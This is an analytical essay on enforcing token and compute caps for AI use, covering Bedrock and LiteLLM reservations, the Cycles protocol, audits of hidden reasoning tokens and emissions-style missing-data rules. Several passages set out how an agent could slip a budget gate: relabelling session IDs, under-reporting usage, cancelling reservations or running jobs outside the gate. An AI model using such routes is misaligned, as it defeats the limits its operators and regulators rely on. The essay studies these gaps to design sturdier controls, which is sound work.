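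AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* explains that Bedrock deducts the input plus max_tokens when a request arrives, adjusts the deduction from time to time while the model is writing, and calculates the final amount at the end. In AWS's example, a customer sends 3,000 tokens of ordinary input and 1,000 that Bedrock stores for reuse, and sets max_tokens to 32,000. The model writes only 1,000 tokens.

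At the start: 3,000 + 1,000 + 32,000 = 36,000

At the end: 3,000 + 1,000 + (1,000 × 5) = 9,000

For as long as the call ran, it tied up as much as 27,000 tokens that it turned out not to need. AWS advises customers to choose a lower max_tokens so that they can run more calls at once, and repeats the example with 1,250:

At the start: 3,000 + 1,000 + 1,250 = 5,250

At the end: 3,000 + 1,000 + (1,000 × 5) = 9,000

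This time the call used far more than Bedrock reserved for it, even though the model stayed below its maximum of 1,250 tokens. (AWS describes the first figure as slightly higher than the second, but it is 3,750 lower.) The reason is the multiplier of 5. In this example each output token uses up five tokens of quota, but the opening deduction counts the possible output only once. A true upper bound would apply the multiplier to both:

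3,000 + 1,000 + (1,250 × 5) = 10,250

Suppose a customer with a quota of 100,000 tokens per minute sends many copies of this request at once. If Bedrock reserved 5,250 tokens for each, it would admit 19, and they would use 171,000. If it reserved 10,250 for each, it would admit nine, and they would use 81,000. The periodic adjustments let Bedrock refuse later requests sooner, but the steps AWS lists for this endpoint don't include stopping a request that is already running.

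The larger reservation of 36,000 is not safe either. An answer of more than 6,400 tokens would exceed it, and one of the full 32,000 would use 164,000. The multiplier also varies by model. It is 5 for Anthropic's models up to version 4.7, 15 for version 4.8 and 10 for several later ones, including Claude Opus 5.5. With a multiplier of 15, the request that reserved 5,250 tokens would settle at 19,000. Most models from other developers have a multiplier of 1, so for them the opening deduction is an upper bound.

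AWS probably loses little by this. If a customer overruns its quota for one minute, Bedrock can make it wait, and customers pay for the tokens they use whatever the quota is. But a cap on total compute that used the same formula would admit too much usage, most clearly from customers who followed the advice to set max_tokens close to the length of their answers.

Another AWS endpoint, bedrock-mantle, handles output differently. Each model has separate quotas for input and output tokens, with no multiplier, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*. When a request arrives, the service checks the input plus max_tokens (or the model's own maximum, if the customer hasn't set max_tokens) against the input quota. It then counts the output against the output quota as the model writes. If that quota runs out, the model stops, and the customer receives the unfinished text with the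 reason for the cut-off. Afterwards the service returns the unused part of the input reservation.

The output quota therefore needs no forecast, since the model stops when the running count reaches the limit. The drawback is wasted work. If ten calls share an output allowance of 100,000 tokens, each needs 20,000 to finish, and nothing limits how many may start, then calls writing at the same speed will all stop at 10,000 tokens. The cap holds, but the user gets ten half-finished answers, whereas reserving 20,000 tokens for each call would have produced five complete ones. It makes sense to reserve first, so that the calls that start can normally finish, and also to cut off any call that exceeds its reservation. A developer could also apply a cut-off to a training run with less waste, because it can save the unfinished model and resume when it has more allowance.

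### Calls that go around the gate

Even a correct reservation doesn't limit calls that the gate never counts. Bedrock's two endpoints have separate quotas even for the same model, so a customer who has used up one quota can continue on the other endpoint. Each of Google's spend caps applies to one service in one project and doesn't stop charges for storage and other resources that run continuously.

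LiteLLM's documentation describes several gaps of this kind. LiteLLM can't reserve money for some image and audio requests because they have no price per token, so it relies on recorded spending instead. It also can't price a batch job in advance, because the customer submits the name of a file rather than the prompts inside it. It releases the job's reservation after submitting the job, and the cost is available when the job finishes. If a company sets an overall budget but runs LiteLLM without a database, the software logs a warning and lets every request through.

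LiteLLM also skips budget checks for models priced at zero, so that users who have spent their budget can still use free models or models that run on the company's own machines. This is sensible for a dollar budget, but models on the company's own machines still use compute, so a compute cap based on the same budget would miss all of that usage.

Session budgets have a further weakness because the program making the call also supplies the session ID. An agent with a $5 session budget could label its next call with a new ID and start again from zero, unless an account-wide budget stopped it. LiteLLM would record every token correctly, but against the wrong session. Splitting one training project into several gets around a per-model cap in the same way.

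The gate can't detect any of this by itself. The only remedies are to place the gate where all the chips are or to look for missing usage by other means.

### Card holds, phone credit and who controls the switch

Payment cards and telephone networks used this method long before anyone sold AI by the token. When a guest checks into a hotel, the hotel may ask the guest's card issuer to hold, say, $500. The guest hasn't paid anything yet but can't spend that $500 elsewhere, which protects the hotel. At check-out the hotel charges $430, and the issuer releases the other $70.

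Prepaid phone credit is a closer match, since nobody knows in advance how long a phone call will last. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019), also known as RFC 8506, is a technical standard for charging prepaid customers in real time. It replaced Hakala's 2005 standard of the same name. The operator checks whether the customer has credit, reserves some of it, deducts the cost when the service is complete and refunds the unused part of the reservation.

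For a long session, the operator can reserve credit in slices. The network equipment that provides the service first asks the server that holds the customer's balance to reserve money for a limited amount of use. When the customer needs more, the equipment reports what they have used and asks for another slice. A final message closes the session. Suppose a customer has $10 of credit and a call costs 10 cents a minute. The operator could reserve 50 cents for every five minutes, instead of all $10 in case the call lasts 100 minutes, and end the call when the credit runs out. The standard also makes one component responsible for detecting duplicate messages, so that the operator doesn't charge a customer twice for the same service.

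The same method would suit an AI agent or a training run of unpredictable length. With slices of 5,000 tokens, the ten calls in the earlier example would reserve 50,000 tokens at the start, so all of them could begin. But if each call needed 20,000 tokens, the allowance would run out when all ten were halfway through, as it does with a cut-off alone. Small slices therefore suit work that usually ends early or can pause without loss.

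In most of these systems, the supplier both measures usage and can cut it off, so customers can't extend their allowance by reporting less. This doesn't guarantee that customers can trust the supplier's count. But when a customer connects through another operator's network, that operator's equipment can do the counting, and the standard requires a commercial agreement between the two companies. Similarly, with a card hold, the bank controls the money, but the hotel provides the final amount.

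With LiteLLM and TokenOps, the company that pays the bill can run the gate itself. This works well against the company's own staff and agents, because they can't alter the settings. TokenOps also keeps AI models out of its enforcement decisions, because Microsoft doesn't want an agent to decide whether to stop itself. But the company can change any limit it has set, and it can turn off LiteLLM's reservations with one line in a configuration file.

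A developer that trains models on its own chips would be in a similar position under a government cap. Even if its gate followed the admission rule exactly, the developer would still control the switch, the meter and the list of jobs that go through the gate. A regulator or compute provider that took over the switch could refuse a job that didn't fit the remaining allowance, but it would still depend on the developer's own figures to settle the reservation.

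## What happens to a reservation when usage is reported low, late or not at all?

A supplier that counts tokens on its own machines can settle a reservation without a report from the customer. Cycles (2026), an open protocol for limiting what AI agents spend, relies on the agent's report. The agent requests permission from a Cycles server, calls the model itself, and then reports what the call cost. The server is outside the path between the agent and the model, so it receives neither the call nor the answer.

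This arrangement lets one server hold a single budget across several AI suppliers without handling private prompts, but settlement depends on the usage the agent reports. In an example from Cycles' documentation, an agent reserves 100 units, uses 63 and reports 63, and the server returns the other 37 to the budget. If the agent reported 20 instead, the server would return 80, because it has nothing to check the report against.

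Among the protocol's core guarantees is "no unaccounted spend", meaning that the ledger always satisfies this equation:

remaining = allocated − spent − reserved − debt

The equation still holds when the figure for "spent" is wrong, because it compares the entries only with each other and not with the agent's actual usage.

### When no report arrives

An agent can crash after reserving budget but before reporting its usage. Cycles gives each reservation a lifetime, by default 60 seconds, followed by five seconds of grace for reports already on their way. If nothing arrives by then, the Cycles server marks the reservation expired and returns the whole amount to the budget. Without this rule, one crashed agent could lock up budget indefinitely. For longer tasks, the agent's software keeps extending a short reservation, so the server can still return the budget soon after a crash.

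The rule gives the right result if the agent crashed before calling the model. If it crashed afterwards, the model has done work that is missing from the ledger. The server can't tell these cases apart because it receives no usage report in either.

Suppose an account has a cap of 100,000 tokens, and each call reserves 20,000 and uses 18,000. An agent that never reports can have five calls open at once. After 65 seconds all five reservations expire, and the full 100,000 is available again. If every call finishes within that time, the agent can fit 1,329 rounds of five calls into a day and use nearly 120 million tokens, while its recorded usage stays at zero. The cap then limits how fast the agent uses tokens instead of how many it uses in total. An operator could notice, since a Cycles server can list expired reservations and there would be 6,645 of them. But the agent can avoid waiting for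 reservations to expire by cancelling them, which returns the full amount immediately, whether or not it has already made the calls.

Software that isn't designed to cheat can make the same mistake. Cycles' client library for the Rust programming language automatically cancels the reservation when a call ends in an error. Often the error means the model never ran, but after a time-out, the supplier may have produced an answer that got lost on the way back. If a usage report fails to get through, the library keeps the reservation alive and resends the report under the same identifier, so the server can't charge twice.

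Computer Agents, a platform for running AI agents, has an administrative billing command that releases reserved budget, as Cycles does. According to its *Cleanup expired billing reservations*, the command expires pending reservations whose time has passed and writes release entries in the ledger.

### Release, hold or forfeit

A system that hears nothing has three reasonable defaults. It can release the reservation, as Cycles does. It can hold the reservation open until someone settles it. Or it can apply forfeiture, which means charging the whole reservation because the user hasn't shown that it used less. For a reservation of 20,000 tokens, the results are:

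| Default | If the call never ran | If the call used 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Charges 0, which is correct | Charges 0, which is 18,000 too low |
| Hold | Blocks 20,000 until someone settles it | Blocks 20,000 until someone settles it |
| Forfeit | Charges 20,000, which is 20,000 too high | Charges 20,000, which is 2,000 too high |

Releasing a reservation when no report arrives makes sense for a company that wants to keep its own agents from overspending. Most of its missing reports will come from crashes, a frozen budget would stop useful work, and the supplier's invoice will eventually show the real cost. With a compute cap, there may be no such invoice to check the reports against, and a count that is too low can hide a breach.

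Holding and forfeiting both keep the cap intact, because the gate counts an open reservation against the allowance just as it counts settled usage. A hold is better for an honest user, who can still send the missing report and get the difference back. But in this example five lost reports would freeze the account, and somebody would have to investigate each one. Forfeiture settles the reservation without an investigation. It also gives the user a reason to report on time, since a prompt report saves 2,000 tokens of allowance here and would save 16,000 if the call had used only 4,000.

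Late reports need their own rule. Suppose five agents each reserve 20,000 tokens under a shared cap of 100,000, and one loses its connection after using 18,000. Its reservation expires, and a sixth agent reserves the returned budget. The other five calls settle at 18,000 each, so the ledger shows 90,000. When the first agent reconnects, the server rejects its report of 18,000 because the reservation has expired. Cycles' developers suggest making a new reservation or accepting the loss, but a new reservation for 18,000 won't fit into the remaining 10,000.

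An agent can also report usage that has already happened by sending Cycles an "event", which deducts directly from the budget. By default, the Cycles server rejects an event that exceeds the remaining budget, so this one fails too. The agents have used 108,000 tokens, 8,000 over the cap, but the ledger still shows 90,000. An operator can choose a different setting, under which the server accepts the event and records a debt, up to a limit, then refuses new reservations until someone clears the debt. This setting is better for a compute cap because it records the breach and stops further use, although it can't undo the computation.

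The same choice arises when an agent reports more usage than it reserved. Under Cycles' default policy, the server refuses the report. For example, an agent might reserve 20,000 tokens and truthfully report using 25,000. Unless it then tries something else, the reservation expires and the ledger records nothing, which is less accurate than a false report of 20,000 would have been.

### Charging before the outcome is known

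*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, September 2026), a draft proposal, makes the opposite assumption about missing reports. It describes a way to let an AI agent act repeatedly within a fixed budget. In its example, an operator allows a purchasing agent to spend up to $2,500 in a day without a person approving each purchase.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. It is an individual draft with no standing as a standard, and it expires in March 2027 unless Schrock replaces it. Nobody has built an independent version, and the prototype by Schrock's team lacks several features the draft requires.

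The draft's main idea is the effect boundary, the point after which the action may have had an effect in the outside world. For a model call, this would be the moment the request leaves for the supplier. The ledger treats the two sides of the boundary differently:

1. The agent reserves an amount, and the ledger sets a deadline for starting the action.
2. Immediately before the action starts, the ledger checks the permission again, marks the action as started, and moves the whole amount from "reserved" to "consumed".
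3. Afterwards, the component that carried out the action reports either that it succeeded or that the outcome is unknown. The full charge stands in both cases.

The ledger refunds a reservation only if its records prove that the action never started, for instance because the deadline passed without a start mark. Even then, it keeps the attempt's identifier so that nobody can reuse it. Schrock accepts that withholding refunds will waste some budget. A refund after a time-out could let the agent pay for the same supplies twice, which Schrock considers worse than the agent having to stop early.

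The final report doesn't include an amount, so an agent can't get part of its budget back by claiming to have used less. This suits a purchase with a known price but wastes budget on model calls, which usually use less than they reserve.

Schrock acknowledges that the scheme relies on the effect adapter, the component that carries out the action, to place the boundary correctly and report outcomes honestly. If the adapter sent the request to the model before asking the ledger to mark the start, the deadline could pass with no mark, and the ledger would refund a call that had run. The draft forbids any route to the action that bypasses the check, but the system's operator has to make sure none exists.

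### Five calls or seventeen

Low reports do more damage than missing ones if the system counts a reservation as used when no report arrives. In an example with the same cap of 100,000 tokens, the agent makes the same calls one at a time, each reserving 20,000 tokens and using 18,000.

With honest reports, the ledger shows 72,000 tokens after four calls. A fifth reservation brings the total to 92,000, so the gate admits it. After the fifth call settles, the ledger shows 90,000. A sixth reservation would bring the total to 110,000, so the gate refuses it, and the agent has used 90,000 tokens.

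Now suppose the agent reports 5,000 tokens per call. After sixteen calls the ledger shows 80,000, which leaves exactly enough room to reserve another 20,000. The gate admits a seventeenth call and refuses the eighteenth. The agent has actually used 17 × 18,000 = 306,000 tokens, more than three times the cap, while the ledger shows 85,000.

For calls made one after another, the number admitted is:

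calls admitted = 1 + (cap − reservation) ÷ reported usage per call, with the division rounded down

| Report for each call | Calls admitted | Ledger shows | Real usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 (true) | 5 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| 5,000 | 17 | 85,000 | 306,000 |
| 1,000 | 81 | 81,000 | 1,458,000 |
| Anything, with no refund on the user's word | 5 | 100,000 | 90,000 |

In every row the gate applies the admission rule correctly, and the ledger total never exceeds the cap. But in the second and third rows, each false settlement frees allowance that the agent has already used. A programming error could cause a false settlement as easily as a lie could, for example if the agent's software reported only the tokens in the answer and left out those in the prompt.

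Forfeiting the reservation when no report arrives wouldn't help, because this agent sends a report on time after every call. The rule even makes a low report more attractive than no report, since the agent now loses 20,000 tokens of allowance if it doesn't report and only 5,000 if it reports falsely. Whether the risk of getting caught outweighs the gain depends on fines and the odds of an audit, which have to come from outside the ledger.

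The cap holds if the gate refuses refunds based on the user's word, because each call then takes 20,000 tokens from the allowance whatever the agent reports. In this example an honest user loses almost nothing, since honest settlement also allows only five calls. The loss is larger when calls use much less than they reserve. If each call used only 4,000 of its 20,000 tokens, honest settlement would admit 21 calls, which would use 84,000 tokens. Without refunds the gate would still admit only five, which would use 20,000 tokens and leave four-fifths of the allowance idle.

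Users can recover much of the unused budget by reserving less for each call. If they limit each call to 5,000 tokens, the gate admits twenty calls, which use 80,000 tokens in total at 4,000 each. This works without trusting usage reports, but something outside the agent's control must stop each call at 5,000 tokens. A Cycles server can't do that because it isn't in the path of the calls. Even if the server never refunded anything, an agent could reserve 20,000 tokens five times, use 50,000 each time and reach 250,000.

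A gate could also give refunds on evidence from someone other than the user. If the supplier signed a receipt for 18,000 tokens, the gate could safely return 2,000, provided the supplier's count was right. A second Internet-Draft, *Cedulon* (2026), applies this idea to payments by agents. It compares the agent's receipts with a record from the payment system to find payments without receipts and receipts without payments. The result is unconditional only if the checker states which period it covers and obtains the payment system's cryptographic key independently, since an agent could otherwise supply a false record to match its false receipts.

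### How US emissions rules fill a gap

Regulators have dealt with missing self-reports for decades. The US Acid Rain Program limits sulphur dioxide from power stations through tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) explains that allowances keep a consistent value only if every plant's emissions are measured accurately, so plants must measure and record their own emissions continuously. Most do this with instruments that sample the gas in the chimney.

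A plant that could count a missing hour as zero would have little reason to repair a failed monitor, so the rules specify what it must enter instead. That number rises as the record gets worse. *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the steps for sulphur dioxide. They depend on the monitor's availability, roughly the share of operating hours for which it has produced valid data.

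| Monitor availability | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | Same |
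| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | Same |

The 90th percentile is the level that nine out of ten past readings didn't exceed. The maximum potential concentration doesn't depend on recent readings, and a plant with no earlier valid data must also use it.

Filling gaps in emissions data with estimates is gentler than forfeiture at first. If a plant's reliable monitor loses a few hours of data, the plant enters a neutral estimate based on an average, much as a gate might charge a user's average usage after a single lost report. In theory, a plant could gain by losing data during a few unusually dirty hours, since the average would come from cleaner ones. If the failures continue, the plant has to enter figures that probably exceed its real emissions and hold allowances to cover them.

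If a plant has equipment that removes sulphur dioxide and can show that it was working properly during the gap, it can replace the maximum potential concentration with a lower figure. That figure is still high. It is the greater of the maximum concentration expected with the equipment running and 1.25 times the highest recent reading with it running.

The harshest substitute values are rare. According to EPA's *Monitoring Insights* (2021), those most likely to overstate emissions made up at most 0.2% of the data on sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide concentrations, and at most 0.5% of the data on nitrogen oxides, oxygen and gas flow. This fits the idea that high substitute values encourage plants to keep their monitors working, but plants may have other reasons to maintain them.

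The rules accept a plant's reading only if it meets quality requirements. The eCFR requires a substitute whenever a certified monitor hasn't recorded a valid, quality-assured hour of data, so a reading that fails those requirements counts as missing. Appendix C to Part 75 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) includes separate instructions for correcting readings from monitors that are consistently off, by applying a "bias adjustment factor" to gas flow and nitrogen oxide readings where necessary. The rules therefore use high substitutes for missing readings and instrument tests to deal with wrong ones. A compute cap that copied only the high substitutes would still admit seventeen calls.

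Federal rules sometimes fill missing data with a neutral estimate rather than a high one. Under the eCFR, plants outside the Part 75 system that report greenhouse gases replace a missing value, such as a fuel's carbon content, with the average of the values before and after it. A neutral estimate is reasonable when the aim is an accurate inventory and no allowance depends on the result.

### Forfeiture that rewards using more

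Cloud contracts often contain a kind of forfeiture with the opposite effect. A customer gets a lower price by committing to pay for a certain amount of usage, and loses whatever it doesn't use. Suppose a company commits to 10,000 GPU-hours a month at $2 each and needs only 7,000. It pays $6,000 for the other 3,000 either way, so it has a reason to fill them with jobs it wouldn't otherwise have thought worth the money.

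A commitment of this kind sets a minimum bill, while a reservation under a cap sets a maximum on use, but the two can create similar habits. If a yearly compute allowance expires in December, a developer with plenty left has a reason to use it up. Similarly, once a gate has deducted 20,000 tokens and won't return any, the user gains nothing by keeping the answer short. Total usage stays below the cap in both cases, but a regulator that also wanted to reduce usage should let unused allowance carry over, or return reserved tokens when there is good evidence that they weren't used.

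### Applying this to a training run

Cycles and the Schrock draft deal with calls and purchases, so extending their rules to training runs is analysis by analogy. Suppose a regulator caps a developer's training at 20 million GPU-hours a year, and the developer wants to use 8,000 H100s for up to 40 days. The most that this run could use is:

8,000 × 24 × 40 = 7.68 million GPU-hours

The regulator deducts the reserved chip time before the run starts. It doesn't need to know the developer's utilisation, because it counts the time the chips are available, whether they are busy or idle. A reservation in FLOP would be much more wasteful, because without a trustworthy utilisation figure the regulator would have to assume peak speed. At a true utilisation of 40%, it would deduct 2.5 times the compute the run used.

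If the run finishes after 36 days, the developer will want 768,000 GPU-hours back. Returning them on the developer's word alone would bring back the problem of the seventeen calls. But if the developer rented the chips, the compute provider may have a record of giving them to another customer on day 37, and the regulator could accept that record as evidence.

Reserving the run in weekly slices of 1.344 million GPU-hours would limit how much a developer could lose by failing to report. The provider would start the next slice only after receiving a report on the last, so a developer that stayed silent would forfeit one week's allowance and have to pause. The effect boundary, after which usage counts against the cap, would be the moment the chips start work. If the provider's equipment failed before then, the developer would get the slice back. If the run crashed on the third day, those three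 days would still count, because the chips had done the work even if the model was useless.

A provider that rents out chips can meet all three conditions for a reliable gate within its own data centres. It can check the allowance and deduct from it in one step, stop the job when the slice ends, and refuse any job without a reservation.

A developer that owns its chips can still meet the first condition, because the regulator can keep the ledger on its own computers. The second condition is in doubt, because the developer alone controls whether a run stops when its slice ends. The third condition, that every job must go through the gate, fails completely. The developer could run 2,000 other chips for 36 days and use 1.728 million GPU-hours without requesting a reservation. There would be nothing to forfeit, and the regulator wouldn't know that a report was missing.

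The regulator could borrow the maximum potential value from the emissions rules and count every hour of the year on every registered chip against the cap, unless the developer showed that the chip had done something else. For 8,000 chips, that is about 70 million GPU-hours. To stay within a cap of 20 million, the developer would have to account for more than 70% of its chip time with evidence that the regulator accepted. This would be a heavy burden for a company that mostly serves customers, but the developer would no longer gain by leaving jobs on those chips out of a report.

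It would do nothing about chips the regulator didn't know existed. Chips are easier to hide than a power station's chimney, because a developer can rent a cluster abroad in another company's name. Hardware that stops a chip from running without a valid allowance could restore the second and third conditions, but only on chips that contain it.

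## Can a customer check token counts it cannot see?

A gate can refund part of a reservation based on a supplier's receipt only if the supplier has counted the tokens correctly. With many AI models the customer can't check the count, because the supplier never shows most of the output tokens it bills for.

Reasoning tokens are the tokens a reasoning model uses to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Customers pay for these tokens, but providers usually return only the answer, perhaps with a short summary of the reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) explains that providers withhold the full reasoning because it is long and messy and because competitors could use it to copy the model.

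*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record for one question to OpenAI's o4-mini. The record lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning and 326 were the answer. The customer could see 11% of the output it paid for.

### How much of the count is hidden

That question had about eight hidden tokens for each visible one. Sun and colleagues measured much higher ratios in 2025, for OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced:

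| Model | Hidden tokens per visible token | Share of output the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 25.03 | 3.8% |
| o3 | 25.35 | 3.8% |
| o1 | 38.71 | 2.5% |
| o3-mini | 46.33 | 2.1% |

*Token Budgets* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 50. It also reports that reservations for calls with long reasoning were 12 to 40 times too large.

A small percentage error in the hidden token count can be larger than the whole answer. At o1's ratio, an answer of 1,000 tokens comes with 38,710 hidden ones. If the provider over-counted those by 10%, it would add 3,871 tokens to the bill, nearly four times the length of the answer, and the customer would see the same text. The reported total also counts against the customer's cap. With a cap of 1 million tokens, the customer could get 25 such answers at the true count but only 22 at the inflated one.

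Researchers have proposed several ways to check hidden token counts. Their work shows what a dishonest provider could do and what an auditor might catch, but not that any named provider overcharges.

### Checking visible text

The simplest check is to multiply the reported tokens by the published price and compare the result with the bill. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, did this for ten unnamed companies that resell access to other firms' models. For GPT-4o, eight charged the expected amount, one charged 7.6% more and one charged 62.8% more.

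Multiplying the reported token count by the listed price shows whether the bill uses that price, but it assumes the count is correct. One of the eight resellers reported 365,097 output tokens, compared with 201,060 from the official service for almost the same amount of input, and its bill still matched its prices. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as longer answers, but this check can't show whether it does.

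Even visible text has no single correct token count, because there is often more than one way to split it. "Tangier, Morocco" can be four tokens, or six if "Morocco" becomes "Mor", "oc" and "co". A provider could report the longer version without changing a letter of the answer. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, describe an audit that looks for this over many answers:

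1. The auditor sends a question and receives the answer with the provider's list of tokens.
2. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. This requires access to the probabilities with which the model picks each token.
3. The auditor subtracts the estimate from the reported count and updates a running score, which starts at 1.
4. If the score ever passes 20, the auditor flags the provider.

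The update is:

new score = old score × (1 + weight × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

If the provider is honest, the differences average to zero, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The risk of wrongly flagging an honest provider is therefore at most 5%, however long the audit lasts.

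A dishonest provider's score tends to grow. The researchers used a weight of 0.07 for one small Llama model. If the provider added one token to every answer and the estimates were perfect, the score would rise by 7% with each answer and pass 20 after 45 answers. If it added three tokens to every answer, the score would pass 20 after 16.

Real estimates are noisy, but in tests on simulated providers the audit caught misreporting within about 70 answers. It didn't flag an honest provider in any of 150 trials per model. It can also use old bills, so it may still catch a provider that starts reporting honestly when the auditor arrives. But the auditor needs to see the text, so the method doesn't cover reasoning that the provider keeps hidden.

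### CoIn: sampling a sealed list

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), short for "Counting the Invisible", proposes a way to audit hidden reasoning without revealing all of it. The provider commits to a fixed list of hidden tokens before it learns which ones the auditor will examine.

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. Using software chosen by the auditor, it converts each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. The two embeddings together form the token's fingerprint.
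2. It turns each fingerprint into a hash, a short code that would change if the fingerprint did. It then combines the codes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until only one code is left. The auditor receives this final code, called the root.
3. A customer who doubts the bill asks for an audit and picks blocks at random, starting with 30% of them. The provider supplies the fingerprints for a tenth of the tokens in each block.
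4. With each fingerprint, the provider sends the other codes needed to recalculate the root. If the result doesn't match, the fingerprint was not on the original list.
5. Two small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens belong in their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the scores are too low, the audit moves on to more blocks. If it runs out of blocks without a pass, CoIn flags the bill, and the customer can ask to see the reasoning itself.

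Step 4 takes little data. The o4-mini question's 2,624 hidden tokens would fit in a list of 4,096 (2¹²) entries, so each check needs only 12 other codes. The step prevents the provider from changing the list after the audit begins, but it can't show that the model wrote everything on it, so step 5 is meant to catch filler.

The researchers tested CoIn on medical, coding, maths and general questions, using DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which is public. They added different kinds of filler and measured how often CoIn detected it. With three filler tokens for every real one, the better version of CoIn caught 94.7% of cases on average. When only 10% of the tokens were forged, CoIn caught 40.1%.

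CoIn argues that a provider has less reason to cheat when the gain is small. That is true of a single answer, but an extra 10% on every bill would be a lot of money for a large provider.

Auditing more answers raises the chance of catching padding, but also the chance of a false alarm. If the provider pads every answer by 10% and each audit has an independent 40.1% chance of catching it, five audits will catch it at least once about 92% of the time. In separate tests of the two networks, one misjudged about 12% of honest samples and the other about 17%, partly because real reasoning includes steps that contribute nothing to the answer. The full audit gives an honest provider further chances to pass, so its false-alarm rate may differ. If that rate were 10%, five audits would flag an honest provider at least once 41% of the time. An auditor should therefore compare the share of flagged answers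 with the share expected from an honest provider, and not treat one alarm as proof.

CoIn also needs the provider's cooperation, because the provider has to build the list for every answer a customer might question. An audit with 256-token blocks exposes the embeddings of about 38% of an honest provider's blocks on average.

### PALACE: predicting the count

Wang and colleagues' PALACE instead estimates how much reasoning an answer should have needed. A customer can't find this out by asking the same question again, because the model may reason for much longer the second time. The length of the question and answer isn't a reliable guide either.

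1. The provider releases a set of sample questions with the full reasoning and answers. Auditors must be able to verify that its own model produced them.
2. The auditor trains a small language model on these samples to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the question and answer alone. It makes separate adjustments for subjects such as maths and coding.
3. The customer submits a real question and answer. PALACE identifies the subject, predicts the hidden count and allows a margin around it.
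4. If the provider's count falls outside the margin, PALACE flags it. Many flags, or a large gap across a whole batch, suggest that the provider is misreporting.

Wang and colleagues tested PALACE on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a related model, where they knew the true counts. One version, built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Average error per answer | Error in the total for all answers |
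|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Maths | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |
| Medical | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |

These predictions are too rough for checking a single bill. With a margin of 33%, PALACE would flag an honest provider on 36% of maths answers and 42% of coding answers. Many errors cancel out over a large batch, so a customer with thousands of maths questions might notice a 30% over-count, but a 5% over-count would be smaller than PALACE's own error.

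PALACE is easier to use than CoIn once the auditor has trained it, because the provider doesn't have to do anything for each audit. But the training samples must be typical of the provider's normal service, and the auditor would probably need new ones whenever the provider released a model that reasons for longer or shorter than the last one.

### Who supplies the evidence

All three audits use material from the provider they are checking: its list for CoIn, its samples and answers for PALACE, and its reported tokens for the statistical audit. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues found in *Token Inflation* (May 2026) that a provider can defeat such audits as long as it controls the evidence. The detection rates above are therefore best read as results against the kinds of cheating each team tested. An auditor that wants a stronger guarantee needs evidence from another source, such as hardware that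 signs a record of what it ran.

An accurate count can also include work that the customer didn't need. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) models competition between providers that choose how much computation to use on each answer. It finds that providers can profit from extra computation even when it hardly improves the answer.

In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 anonymous services for signs that they were secretly making visible answers longer. They sent each service 20 questions twice, once as written and once with an added prompt to lengthen the answer. A service that already stretches its answers should respond less to that prompt. The test flagged seven services, but Chen and colleagues stress that this isn't proof of misconduct, since they couldn't see how the services were set up. They also assumed that every service counted its tokens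 correctly.

Padding of this kind inflates the customer's bill, but a compute cap should still count it because the chips did the work. Tokens that exist only in the provider's report should not count toward the cap. An audit for a cap therefore has to establish whether the computation happened, while a customer also wants to know whether it was worth paying for.

### When the temptation is to count too little

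Sellers gain from counting too many tokens, which uses up part of the customer's allowance but still keeps actual usage within the cap. Developers under a cap gain from counting too few, and this can hide a breach.

PALACE could help detect under-counting because it compares the reported count with a prediction, so it can flag counts that are too low as well as too high. The statistical audit would need to reverse its subtraction so that the score rises when the provider reports fewer tokens than expected. CoIn is harder to adapt because it samples from the list the provider submits. It would miss any tokens a developer left off, just as an auditor working from a job log misses unlisted jobs.

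CoIn and PALACE can only be trusted if the reporting party doesn't choose the evidence. In CoIn, someone else must pick the sample after the provider has committed to its list, and in PALACE, someone else must make sure the training samples are typical. A regulator could apply CoIn's rule to a developer's job log by requiring the developer to commit to the log each day before an auditor picks the entries to inspect.

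But these audits start with a customer who has a question, an answer and a bill. If a developer uses its own model to write training data, no outsider has any of the three. A training run doesn't produce them, so an auditor would have to find other records to compare with the developer's count.

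## When does a party that reports its own usage tell the truth?

A company that could falsify part of a usage report without an auditor noticing may still tell the truth if it expects to lose by lying. Economists usually analyse this decision with a model from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). In this model, a person breaks the law if they expect to gain more that way than by spending their time and money on something else.

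### What a fine has to outweigh

For a company that cares only about profit, a cap holds if:

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from exceeding the cap

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $200 million by exceeding its cap and releasing a model early. If the only penalty were the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53, the developer would come out $199 million ahead even if the regulator caught it every time, so no audit rate could deter it.

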